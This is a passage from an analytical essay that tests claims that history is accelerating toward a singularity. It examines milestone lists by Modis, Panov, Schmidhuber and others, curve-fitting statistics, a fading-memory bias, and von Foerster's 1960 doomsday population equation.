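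Korotayev did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. It has twenty turning points, from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Panov had calculated that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before and that the phases would converge on 2004. Korotayev's method gave 2027, with an R-squared of 0.9991. The 23-year difference comes only from how the two men fitted the curve.

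Korotayev had many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones, but he took the pattern seriously because Modis and Panov had compiled their lists without knowing of each other's work and had no source in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian scholarship. The lists barely resemble each other for the long stretch between the first complex animals and modern humans, yet almost the same curve fits both. This is good evidence that the curve doesn't come from one compiler's quirks, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that all compilers share a bias towards recent events.

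Korotayev attributes the near match between 2027 and 2029 largely to coincidence and warns against making much of it. He also rejects a literal reading of the curves as forecasts. On that reading, the curve for Modis's list puts the next milestones after 1995 at about 2012, 2020 and 2024, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution. By the start of 2026, it implies two such events every three years, and the curve for Panov's list implies nearly two a year. Korotayev instead treats the singularity date as a sign that acceleration is giving way to slowdown. He thinks this shift began in the early 1970s, when world population growth stopped following its own hyperbolic curve.

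The lists of milestones provide almost no evidence of a slowdown, though one may have happened. The last gap in each list runs from 1950 to the 1990s, so neither list contains a rate for any period that began after the supposed slowdown. Korotayev has to bring in evidence from population and economic growth, and if that evidence settles the question, the date from the milestones adds little.

### Human history on its own

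A list limited to human history avoids treating the first mammals and the steam engine as events of the same kind. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, by Leonid Grinin and colleagues, divides the past 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and the present "scientific-cybernetic" system. Each system has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as one technological shift. The phases shorten from 10,000 years for the first to 26 years for 1929–1955, but the next phase, 1955–1995, lasts 40 years.

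*A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020) fits a hyperbola to these phases and gets a singularity in 2018, with an R-squared of 0.98. That date had passed by the time the paper appeared, and the paper notes that the rate of technological change would already have become infinite if the fit were right. Its main calculation therefore adds phases that haven't happened yet, starting in 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080, with the last ending in 2090. Fitting the longer series raises the R-squared to 0.99 and moves the singularity to 2106.

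This procedure is close to circular. The lengths of the future phases come from the proportions of earlier cycles, in which the later phases are always much shorter than the early ones. Using those proportions guarantees that the gaps will start shrinking again, so a hyperbola fitted to the result will show acceleration. The slight improvement in R-squared is no evidence that the future phases are right, because the same theory produced them. Grinin and his colleagues separately argue that ageing societies will demand better medicine, leading to a new burst of technology after the 2030s, but the curve does not support that argument.

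In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed the great breakthroughs in computing as the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer in the 1830s, the theory and first working machines of the 1930s, and the web in 1990. The gaps between them are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. He continued the halving and arrived at another radical change by 2015 and convergence by about 2040.

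He then tested 2040 against all of human history. Counting back from that year in 80-year lifetimes, he found that the major chapters of history books fell 512 lifetimes before it, then 256, then 128, halving each time, with an error of about 10%. Farming comes at 128 lifetimes (about 8200 BCE), the start of the Industrial Revolution at 4 (1720), and the personal computer and the web at one half (2000).

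The entries are broad enough to make this fairly easy. The 1400 entry includes an empire stretching from Korea to Germany, the invention of guns, Chinese ocean voyages, European printing and the Reformation. These span about three centuries, but a 10% error allows only 64 years either way.

The forecast for 2015 did better than most in this field. Neural networks transformed AI in the years around that date, although in *The New AI*, an earlier statement of the idea, Schmidhuber expected any upheaval to involve provably optimal methods of searching for programs, which are still impractical. With only one forecast to judge, its rough success is hard to interpret, especially as someone who works in AI might have expected progress in the field without extrapolating from events as far back as the seventeenth century.

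Schmidhuber is frank about the method's weakness. He was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence himself, and says this may lead him to notice patterns that suit him. He also imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later, and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first. If the gaps kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to 24 years, and history would have converged in about 1540.

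| List of events | Who calculated the date, and how | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, 28 milestones since the big bang | Sum of the gaps in Modis's exponential forecast | about 2020 |
| The same, without the big bang | Korotayev, fitted hyperbola | 2029 |
| Panov, 20 turning points since the origin of life | Panov, constant ratio | 2004 |
| The same | Korotayev, fitted hyperbola | 2027 |
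| *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, past phases only | Its authors, fitted hyperbola | 2018 |
| The same, with forecast phases | Grinin and colleagues, fitted hyperbola | 2106 |
| Schmidhuber, chapters of human history | Halving intervals counted back from a chosen date | 2040 |

The seven dates span a century, and three have passed. Korotayev reports that the historian Henry Adams calculated a singularity from human history as early as 1909, getting 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

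### What a high R-squared is worth

The R-squared of 0.999 is less remarkable than it would be if the two quantities had been measured separately, because both come from the same list of dates. The time left at any milestone is the next gap plus all the gaps after it, so the fit compares each gap with a total that includes it. When gaps shrink quickly, the next gap makes up a large part of that total, so the two almost inevitably rise and fall together.

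The wide range of the data also helps keep the R-squared high. The gaps in Modis's list run from six billion years to 45 years, a span of eight powers of ten, so getting a gap wrong by a factor of two is a tiny error by comparison. If someone built a list of the same length and span by picking each event at random between the previous event and the present, the typical gap would miss the curve by a factor of nearly three, but the R-squared would still be about 0.97.

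Modis's milestones fit much better than that, with a typical miss of only about 20%, which may be partly due to how he found them. He sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically into the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. If each bucket's width is a fixed multiple of the next, the peaks inside them will tend to be spaced in a fixed ratio too, which is the pattern Korotayev later found. Modis says the clusters were visible before he chose the buckets, so the buckets may not have created the whole effect. Panov's list fits equally well without buckets, so its regularity needs another explanation, perhaps how people choose milestones.

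R-squared is also almost useless for choosing between singularity dates. Repeating Korotayev's fit on Modis's dates, with the exponent fixed at 1, gives an R-squared of 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, 0.9988 for 2010 or 2050, and 0.998 for 2100. The 2100 fit is noticeably worse for the twentieth-century milestones, but those are only a few of the 26 points, so they barely affect R-squared. A high R-squared mostly confirms the obvious fact that the listed events are sparser in the distant past.

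### The S-curve alternative

Modis preferred the logistic curve, or S-curve, which describes, for instance, the growth of a rabbit population filling a meadow. The curve rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. If total complexity follows an S-curve, the complexity added by each milestone rises and then falls, so the gaps between milestones shrink and then widen again.

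Well before its midpoint, an S-curve is practically the same as an exponential. The amount added at milestone number $n$ in Modis's fit equals a pure exponential divided by $(1+e^{u})^2$, where $u = 0.77(n-27.9)$. Dividing by this factor lowers the exponential by only about 4% five milestones before the midpoint, far less than the uncertainty in the data, but by 75% at the midpoint. Since Modis's midpoint comes at the very end of his list, more than twenty of his data points are of no use in deciding between the curves. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* accepts that his data could be either the first half of an S-curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

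The forecasts, by contrast, diverge immediately. The exponential puts the next milestone 13 years after 1995, and the S-curve puts it 38 years after. Three milestones later, the gap between milestones is 1.4 years on the exponential and 124 years on the S-curve.

Modis chose the S-curve partly on common sense and partly because it fitted the data better. He measured fit with chi-squared, which compares the misfit with the estimated errors. For a good fit, it should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. Chi-squared was 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom for the S-curve, and 28.3 with 25 for the exponential. Both fits are acceptable, but an improvement of 8.1 from one extra constant would normally be good evidence for the S-curve.

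The improvement, and with it the case that acceleration has ended, depends largely on one long gap. The last two gaps in Modis's list are 50 and 45 years, whereas a steady ratio of 0.47 would have made the second about 24. Another milestone between 1950 and 1995, such as the microprocessor, would have removed much of the evidence for a peak. The crucial dates are mostly Modis's own, since he added his list to the other twelve partly because they neglected the twentieth century. When a milestone had only one entry, he couldn't estimate its error from the spread between authors, so he assigned it the average error from the rest of the data. He acknowledges that chi-squared doesn't capture all the uncertainties.

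Events since then have favoured the S-curve, at least by Modis's own scoring. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, observed that none had appeared. The S-curve's next milestone wasn't due until about 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones are a failure for the constant-ratio rule, though a less strict judge might have counted the smartphone for 2008.

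Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones, from the control of fire to AI, and dates AI, together with big data and social media, to 2023. That is 28 years after the internet. The exponential had predicted the next milestone after 13 years and the S-curve after 38, so the S-curve was closer, but neither was very accurate.

In the 2026 analysis, AI is at the peak of the curve, and the next milestone, a cluster that includes nanotechnology and quantum computing, comes around 2050. Both positions are forecasts. Modis defines the complexity a milestone adds by the time until the next one, so no one can calculate AI's value until another milestone arrives. He instead fits the curve to the first thirteen milestones and extrapolates it to estimate AI's position.

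The gaps in the new list don't yet show a slowdown. Since the Industrial Revolution they have been 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest is the shortest. Applying the constant-ratio formula to the gaps since the Renaissance gives an average ratio of 0.56, which puts the next milestone in about 2039 and a singularity in about 2059. The fourteen milestones, all selected by one person, therefore fit either a world that has reached its fastest pace of change or one that has a few decades of acceleration left.

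## Whether the pattern depends on which events are counted

Modis, Panov and Schmidhuber compiled their lists to study the pace of history, and any of them might have favoured events that fitted a pattern. Economists and historians have listed technological revolutions for other reasons. If the gaps between events really did shrink, they should shrink in those lists too.

### Lists made for other purposes

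The economist Carlota Perez wanted to explain why new technologies so often bring financial bubbles. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she counted five revolutions since the late eighteenth century. Tahan (2006), in *The Nanotechnology R(evolution)*, gives her starting dates as 1771 for the Industrial Revolution, 1829 for steam and railways, 1875 for steel, electricity and heavy engineering, 1908 for oil, cars and mass production, and 1971 for information and telecommunications. The gaps between these dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years.

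The first three gaps between revolutions on Perez's list shrink fairly steadily, so someone in 1910 who had her first four dates could have extrapolated the trend in the usual way. The average ratio of each gap to the one before is 0.75, which would have put the next revolution in about 1933 and the singularity date in about 2009. On her list, the next revolution came in 1971, after the longest gap of all.

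Perez's list, however, is tied to a theory that predicts roughly even gaps. As Tahan describes it, investors pile into a new technology until a bubble forms and bursts. Governments then change the rules, and the technology spreads until it runs out of profitable uses. This cycle usually takes about fifty years, and the average gap on her list is exactly fifty. A theory of half-century cycles can bias a list towards even gaps, just as a theory of acceleration can bias one towards shrinking gaps. On a fifty-year cycle, the next revolution was due in about 2021, so her list can also support the view that another revolution is near, even without acceleration.

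Tahan, a physicist, adds three entries to Perez's five, each with a question mark: bio-engineering in 1980, a "second industrial revolution" in 1991, and atom-by-atom nanotechnology in 2030–50. The gaps after 1971 are then 9, 11 and 39–59 years. They lengthen, although Tahan expects such revolutions to come "with increasing frequency" because more people and money are going into innovation. Dropping the entries for 1980 and 1991 leaves a gap of 59–79 years, which doesn't fit his expectation either. However, the last date is a guess about one technology, and other revolutions could come before it.

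The most useful part of Tahan's scheme is that it sorts revolutions by size. Perez's five are "major" revolutions, ranked below two "great" ones and above "minor" ones, such as personal computing and mobile phones, and "micro" ones, such as digital music. Tahan takes the idea of two great revolutions from the management writer Peter Drucker, who described the first in a 1965 lecture to historians of technology. That revolution began around 5000 BCE, when people settled around irrigated land and developed governments, armies and writing. The second began in Britain around 1750 and is still going on. The two began about 6,750 years apart, but a single interval can't show whether the gaps between great revolutions are shrinking.

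Mixing revolutions of different sizes produces apparent acceleration. A list could combine irrigation and the Industrial Revolution from the top level, electricity and information technology from the next, and personal computing, mobile phones and global networking from the one below. The gaps would shrink from thousands of years to about a century and then to a few years, although neither of the top two levels shows a steady trend by itself. The usual list of eight revolutions looks a lot like this, since its entries become narrower in scope towards the present.

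The acceleration can remain even when only revolutions of similar size are counted. Grinin and Grinin, in *Global Technological Transformations*, count three "production revolutions", each of which has to transform the whole economy and raise productivity enormously. The agrarian one started about 12,000 years ago, the industrial one in the fifteenth century, with seafaring and water-powered machinery, and the "cybernetic" one in the 1950s. These are the largest revolutions they recognise, and the gaps between them are roughly 11,500 and 500 years.

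But Grinin and Grinin say they select the facts most important to the process that led to the present, and interpret them in light of its results. This is a reasonable way to explain how the modern world came about, but it makes their list weak evidence about the pace of change. It would leave out a development that transformed life for a thousand years and then led nowhere, and most of the time in which such developments could have occurred lies in the distant past.

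### General-purpose technologies

Economists have a more careful way of choosing which inventions to count. They look for general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and make other inventions possible. Electricity is the standard example. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), a history of growth over the last ten thousand years, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 of them. The last is nanotechnology, which they expect in the twenty-first century.

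| Period | Technologies | Number | Average per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000–1000 BCE | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 | 0.09 |
| 1000 BCE–1400 CE | Waterwheel | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1400–1700 | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1700–1800 | Steam engine, factory system | 2 | 2 |
| 1800–1900 | Railway, iron steamship, internal-combustion engine, electricity | 4 | 4 |
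| 1900–2000 | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 | 7 |

The rate of listed events falls by about half after the Iron Age begins, then rises in every later period. Among lists that were not compiled to show acceleration, this one supports it best. It has more entries than the usual list, and a long, nearly empty stretch in the middle suggests that nobody arranged it to look smooth.

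The rise since 1700 depends heavily on how finely one divides the entries. The motor vehicle and the aeroplane could count as uses of the internal-combustion engine, and the railway and the iron steamship as uses of steam. Lean production, a way of running factories with very little stock, made famous by Toyota, could count as a refinement of mass production, and the internet as a use of computers. With these mergers, the count stays at 2 for the eighteenth century but falls from 4 to 2 for the nineteenth and from 7 to 3 for the twentieth. A defender of the longer list could fairly reply that railways changed where people lived and worked in ways that pumping engines did not.

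Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by the same economists, set out six criteria for membership:

- It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers do with the chips that engineers use computers to design.
- It makes possible many later inventions that are not part of it.
- Some of those inventions transform the economy, and often society and politics.
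- It has no close substitute.
- It has many uses, or one use that matters across most of the economy.
- It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

None of these criteria includes a date, and Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave out any effect on economic growth so that people can study it separately. The economic historian Alexander Field had objected that a felt-tipped pen is a general-purpose innovation too. They answer him with the fourth criterion, which excludes the pen because it has plenty of substitutes.

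The criteria still don't settle how long the list should be. Technologies range continuously from the very specific to the very general, and Bekar and colleagues accept that the boundary is uncertain. They report that scholars are sharply divided. Some recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution (steam, electricity and, less certainly, information technology), while others recognise many more. A list of three technologies has only two intervals between them, which is too few to show a trend.

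The last criterion also makes recent entries hard to judge. According to Bekar and colleagues, the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but the date of the change is arguable. Any list will therefore tend to miss technologies that are still crude when it is compiled. That would make the twentieth-century count too low and understate the acceleration.

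Compilers can also wrongly include technologies because they seem promising. Bekar and colleagues say that the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology was clear early on, but that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential and never became efficient enough to be widely used. Nobody lists an ancient technology for what it might have become, so this mistake adds entries only near the present.

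### How fading memory produces acceleration

People know more about recent events than about distant ones, which can bias even a compiler who has no theory and applies consistent criteria. If knowledge of past events fades in a certain way, a steady history will appear to accelerate towards the present.

Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, one a year, and that the chance of someone remembering an event is proportional to 1 divided by its age. The number of remembered events between the ages $a_1$ and $a_2$ is then

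$$N = \int_{a_1}^{a_2} \frac{k}{a}\,da = k \ln\frac{a_2}{a_1}$$

where $k$ measures how good people's memories are. The number depends only on the ratio of the two ages. As many remembered events lie between 10 and 100 years ago as between 100 and 1,000 years ago, even though the second period is ten times as long.

If each tenfold span of age holds five remembered events, $k$ is about 2.17, and people remember 22% of the events from ten years ago and 0.2% of those from a thousand years ago. If the remembered events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is $10^{-1/5}$, or 0.63, times as old as the one before it. Each gap is therefore also 0.63 times the previous gap.

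The next table applies this to two observers, one living in 1500 and the other in 2000.

| Age of the event in years | Date for an observer in 1500 | Date for an observer in 2000 | Years until the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1000 | 369 |
| 631 | 869 | 1369 | 233 |
| 398 | 1102 | 1602 | 147 |
| 251 | 1249 | 1749 | 93 |
| 158 | 1342 | 1842 | 58 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | 37 |
| 63 | 1437 | 1937 | 23 |
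| 40 | 1460 | 1960 | 15 |
| 25 | 1475 | 1975 | 9 |
| 16 | 1484 | 1984 | 6 |
| 10 | 1490 | 1990 | – |

Both observers find the constant-ratio rule. The last gap is 0.585 times the age of the last event, and multiplying it by $0.63/0.37$ to sum the remaining gaps gives exactly the age of that event. The first observer therefore calculates a singularity date of 1500, and the second calculates 2000. Each will conclude that history is converging on their own lifetime, although nothing has accelerated.

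Real lists resemble this one closely. The list in *Economic Transformations* includes 23 technologies that already existed. Eight are more than a thousand years old and come from a period of roughly 10,000 years, eight come from the roughly 900 years after that, up to 1900, and seven come from the 100 years of the twentieth century. The fourteen milestones on Modis's recent list are spread similarly. Grouping them by their age in 2025 into six spans, each covering a tenfold range of ages, gives 3, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 milestones, from the oldest span to the newest.

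Any one of these lists alone can't show whether revolutions have become more frequent or people have forgotten more of the older ones. If the true rate of revolutions followed a hyperbola with a singularity date close to the present, and people remembered every revolution perfectly, the list would look just the same as one shaped by forgetting.

However, the lists are inconsistent with both effects operating at full strength. If revolutions became more frequent in proportion to 1/age, and the share of them that people remember was also proportional to 1/age, the number of entries per year would be proportional to 1/age squared. Each tenfold span would then hold ten times as many entries as the next older one, which is far from what these lists show. Either one effect accounts for the whole pattern or each accounts for part of it, so any forgetting means that the real acceleration was slower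 than the lists suggest.

### Kurzweil's chart and its critics

Critics have raised this objection to Kurzweil's charts since they appeared. The blogger Kevin Drum made a version of it in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Kurzweil's chart of milestones ended about thirty years before the present, so Drum extended the line to the present and asked why the Singularity wasn't already imminent instead of forty years away.

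Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that a valid extrapolation needs a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical one. He is right that a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the line can't arrive at the present. But as Korotayev pointed out, Kurzweil's milestones form a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. By that standard, Kurzweil can still extrapolate his computer chip trends, which he plots against linear time, but he can't use the milestone chart to predict any date.

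Kevin Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, takes Drum's point further. Kelly argues that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have pointed to 1800, and that one drawn when people built the first cities would have pointed to that time. He adds that switching to ordinary axes doesn't help, because an exponential curve looks nearly vertical wherever it ends, and after another ten years of growth the old vertical part looks flat.

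Kelly's argument about steepness is correct for exponential growth, and it undermines any attempt to date the Singularity by when a curve "looks vertical". His claim that any chart with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity now is too strong. Kurzweil's chart plots the gap after each event against the event's age, so American presidential elections would form a flat line at four years. Events that converged on 2045 would follow a sloping line through the distant past, then level off in the last few decades before 2005. The chart therefore doesn't make every set of events appear to converge on the present, but the levelling-off would be easy to miss because it would affect only the last few points.

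When Kelly reposted the essay, one reader objected that the argument works for smooth exponentials, but a phase transition is a change in the rules and needn't show up as a change in rate. Water, for example, warms steadily until it boils. This is a fair defence of the idea that something abrupt could happen, but if the spacing of past events needn't give any warning, we can't rely on it to predict a date.

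Schmidhuber raised this problem with his own series. He suggested that human memory and history books might give equal space to intervals that double in length as they go further back. Events between two and four lifetimes ago would get as much space as those between four and eight. This is the same rule as 1/age, and with one major chapter per interval it produces exactly the halving he had found. He also observed that the historians whose lists Kurzweil collected were all contemporaries, so they probably shared a bias. He imagined a historian in 1525 who expects history to converge in about 1540, which matches the observer in the table's second column except for a slightly different date.

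Modis came to a similar view. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reprints a passage that he got into a 2012 book on the singularity over its editor's vehement objections. In it he asks whether there may be no acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. He wrote that the fading of importance with time would "by itself" be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

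He now thinks this worry has limited force, for three reasons. First, the most important events should still be remembered, however long ago they happened. Second, his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too short a period for people to have forgotten anything that important. Third, people recognise great milestones quickly. They saw the importance of the internet and AI at once, and expected nuclear energy before it arrived.

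The reply about forgetting is reasonable, since no historian has lost track of an invention on the scale of the steam engine since 1500. But a list can still be biased if people give recent events more weight than they will deserve later. Modis's Facebook story is about that mistake, and his own latest milestone includes social media. His claim about quick recognition also fits the internet better than the computer, which took decades to meet the six criteria of Bekar and colleagues.

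### Whether agreement between lists helps

The best reply to the charge of bias is that many lists of events show the same pattern. Kurzweil's chart alone combined fifteen lists. If the compilers made their mistakes independently, those mistakes should mostly have cancelled out.

Agreement is much less impressive when the mistakes are related. If the errors in any two of $n$ lists have a correlation of $\rho$, the lists together are worth only

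$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With fifteen lists and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. Adding more lists hardly helps, because even an infinite number would be worth only two.

The lists used in this debate may be related for several reasons, including shared material. Sagan's cosmic calendar appears among Kurzweil's fifteen lists and in both of Modis's collections, and one of Kurzweil's other charts used Modis's data.

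Modis's latest collection shows how hard it is to get fresh opinions. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. The final data contain lists by Sagan, by the laureate Paul Boyer and by Modis himself with a colleague, plus 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. Four more scientists and engineers contributed only one or two milestones each, after seeing a list, and Modis says they "tacitly approved" the rest. ChatGPT's training text probably includes many earlier lists, so its answers are better evidence of what people usually say than of whether they are right. Modis treats events that appear at least twice in the data as major milestones, so repetition from a common source can make an event look more important.

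Panov's list is a better case, because he and Modis worked independently, which rules out copying. But both men compiled their lists around the end of the twentieth century. Because memory of the past fades, two people writing in the same decade will both know more about 1950 than about 950, even if they have never met, and their lists will converge on nearly the same date. Lists by contemporaries can therefore agree even if they are all wrong.

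Defenders of acceleration can also point to quantities that people measure or estimate without choosing any milestones. World population, for instance, grew about twelve times as fast in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as it had on average before. No plausible error in the early estimates would remove a difference that large. So Modis's suggestion that there may have been no acceleration at all is very hard to maintain over the whole of history.

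The growth figures support the claim that growth accelerated, but they don't show that the gaps between revolutions shrank. A rise in the growth rate between 1700 and 1900 is compatible with revolutions coming every fifty years since then. Predicting the next revolution from the growth figures therefore requires a theory that connects growth rates to the timing of revolutions. The figures also don't establish how much of the pattern in the lists is due to better memory of recent events, since both memory and real acceleration could contribute.

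### Henry Adams's forecast of 1921

If memory creates the convergence, people in earlier periods should have found history converging on their own time. The American historian Henry Adams is one example. In his 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he borrowed the idea of phases from chemistry, where a substance can change abruptly from solid to liquid to gas. He believed human thought passed through phases in the same way, each shorter than the last.

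Under Adams's rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the phase before it. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600, the time of Galileo, to 1900, so it lasted 300 years. The rule implies that the religious phase before it lasted 90,000 years. The electric phase would last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase would follow for about four more. Thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

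Adams also tried extending the mechanical phase by a century, to 2000. The electric phase then lasts 20 years and the ethereal phase about four and a half, so the limit comes in about 2025. This is close to Korotayev's dates of 2027 and 2029, but it doesn't independently support them, because each year added to the mechanical phase delays the limit by about a year and Adams chose to add a round hundred.

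A worse problem is that the rule's answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would have ended in 1905, four years before Adams wrote. In decades, the electric phase lasts until 1955 and the ethereal phase until 1978. Repeated square roots also approach one rather than zero, so if Adams had continued past the ethereal phase, his phases would have settled at about a year each, and there would have been no singularity date.

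Adams's forecast still shows that in 1909, a century before the current predictions, a learned person who had lived through the arrival of electric light, the telephone, X-rays and radioactivity could believe that change was about to reach its limit. He put that limit 12 years ahead, about as far as one would expect from the fading-memory explanation. But his forecast is weak evidence for any theory of how people remember, because he derived the date from the length of one phase and a formula, not from a list of events, and his alternative date was 116 years ahead.

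A later case fits the explanation less well. In a 1983 book, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed the great changes in how people saw the universe, which he called "mindsteps", and fitted an equation to the times between them. The equation predicted the next mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with a limit in 2053. If his list had reflected only the 1/age rule, the limit should have been close to 1983, not seventy years later. The 2021 prediction could be called a near hit if generative AI counts as a mindstep. But the equation was fitted to very few events, so the limit is highly uncertain.

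### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, researchers would set the criteria before looking at any dates. The criteria would cover how large a change must be to count, how widely a technology must spread, and when to treat two technologies as one. The six criteria of Bekar and colleagues are a good start, but they leave the last question to judgement. It would be better if the people applying the criteria didn't know what the test was for, and if several of them worked separately so that others could see how often they disagreed.

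A test of the pattern would also need lists of events compiled at different dates. Encyclopaedias, world histories and school textbooks go back centuries, and most of their writers had no interest in singularities. If revolutions really are converging on a fixed date, extrapolating from lists made in 1800, 1900 and 2000 should give the same date each time. If the pattern appears because people remember recent events better than older ones, later lists should give later singularity dates.

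The two explanations predict very different gaps in an old list. Suppose that revolutions are converging on 2045 and that each gap is 0.63 times the one before. The gap after an event in 1800 would be about 90 years, and earlier gaps would be longer, so a list compiled in 1800 should contain no gap shorter than 90 years. If the fading-memory rule is right instead, the same list should have gaps of 9 and 6 years among its latest entries, as in the worked example for 2000.

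Writers in 1800 couldn't have known which recent inventions would matter, so their latest entries would be unreliable under either explanation. Ignoring everything from the fifty years before each list appeared would still leave a clear difference between the explanations, because the fading-memory rule predicts gaps of about 37 years at an age of 100, well under the 90-year minimum. But doing the same with today's lists would remove most of the entries that determine the singularity date.

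## Population, ideas and faster-than-exponential growth

Estimates of world population are a separate test of whether history has accelerated, because they don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. They can still be badly wrong, especially for ancient times.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), the source of the singularity date of 13 November 2026, starts from the standard biological model of population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people were different because people can communicate and cooperate. A large human population might act like a single player in a game against nature, and play better as it grew. Their model therefore has the growth rate rise with population, which produces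 a hyperbola.

They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, discarded any that looked like copies of others, and found the constants that fitted best:

$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The formula's typical error was about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, each doubling of the population takes roughly half the time left before the singularity date. The decimal in 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Naming the day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as von Foerster and colleagues pointed out.

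The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 13% above |
| 1993 | 5.47 | 5.58 | 2% above |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.17 | 10% below |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.23 | 91% below |

For more than thirty years, the real population stayed ahead of the formula. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who noted that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, and that population fell behind it from about 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found population still ahead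 in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The curves are so close at that point that the year they cross depends on rounding.

Thirty-three years of success sounds impressive, but on this curve it covers only one doubling. The next 33 years would have contained infinitely many.

### How regular the growth was

On a simple hyperbola, with an exponent of exactly 1, any two population figures determine the singularity date:

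$$T = t_2 + (t_2-t_1)\frac{N_1}{N_2-N_1}$$

This makes it possible to check whether different periods imply the same date. The figures up to 1990 in the next table come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which takes most of them from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The last row uses the UN estimates.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Singularity date |
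|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 170–265 | 2788 |
| 1000–1500 | 265–425 | 2328 |
| 1500–1700 | 425–610 | 2159 |
| 1700–1800 | 610–900 | 2010 |
| 1800–1900 | 900–1,625 | 2024 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625–3,019 | 2030 |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019–5,333 | 2029 |
| 2000–2025 | 6,170–8,230 | about 2100 |

The four periods between 1700 and 1990 all give dates within twenty years of one another, so the acceleration over those three centuries was very regular. Someone in 1800 with good figures for the previous century would have calculated 2010. Fading memory would have put the date close to 1800, so the acceleration was real and not an effect of fading memory.

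The pattern did not hold for two thousand years, however. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, but extrapolating from Kremer's population figures for the years 1 and 800 puts it in 3517. Their formula also implies a population of only 95 million in the year 1, little more than half of Kremer's figure.

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reached a similar conclusion from estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. He found that population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE and somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700. It followed the steep hyperbola, with a singularity date of 2030, only after that. His fitted curves cross in 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. He attributes the change to the Industrial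 Revolution and fossil fuels, but the date fits that explanation poorly because it is two decades before Newcomen's steam engine.

### Kremer's idea feedback

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger population would grow faster, without saying exactly how. Kremer, an economist, derived this result from a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people.

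He starts with farming on a fixed amount of land. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $P$ the population. Output is $AP^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is output divided by population:

$$y = AP^{\alpha-1}$$

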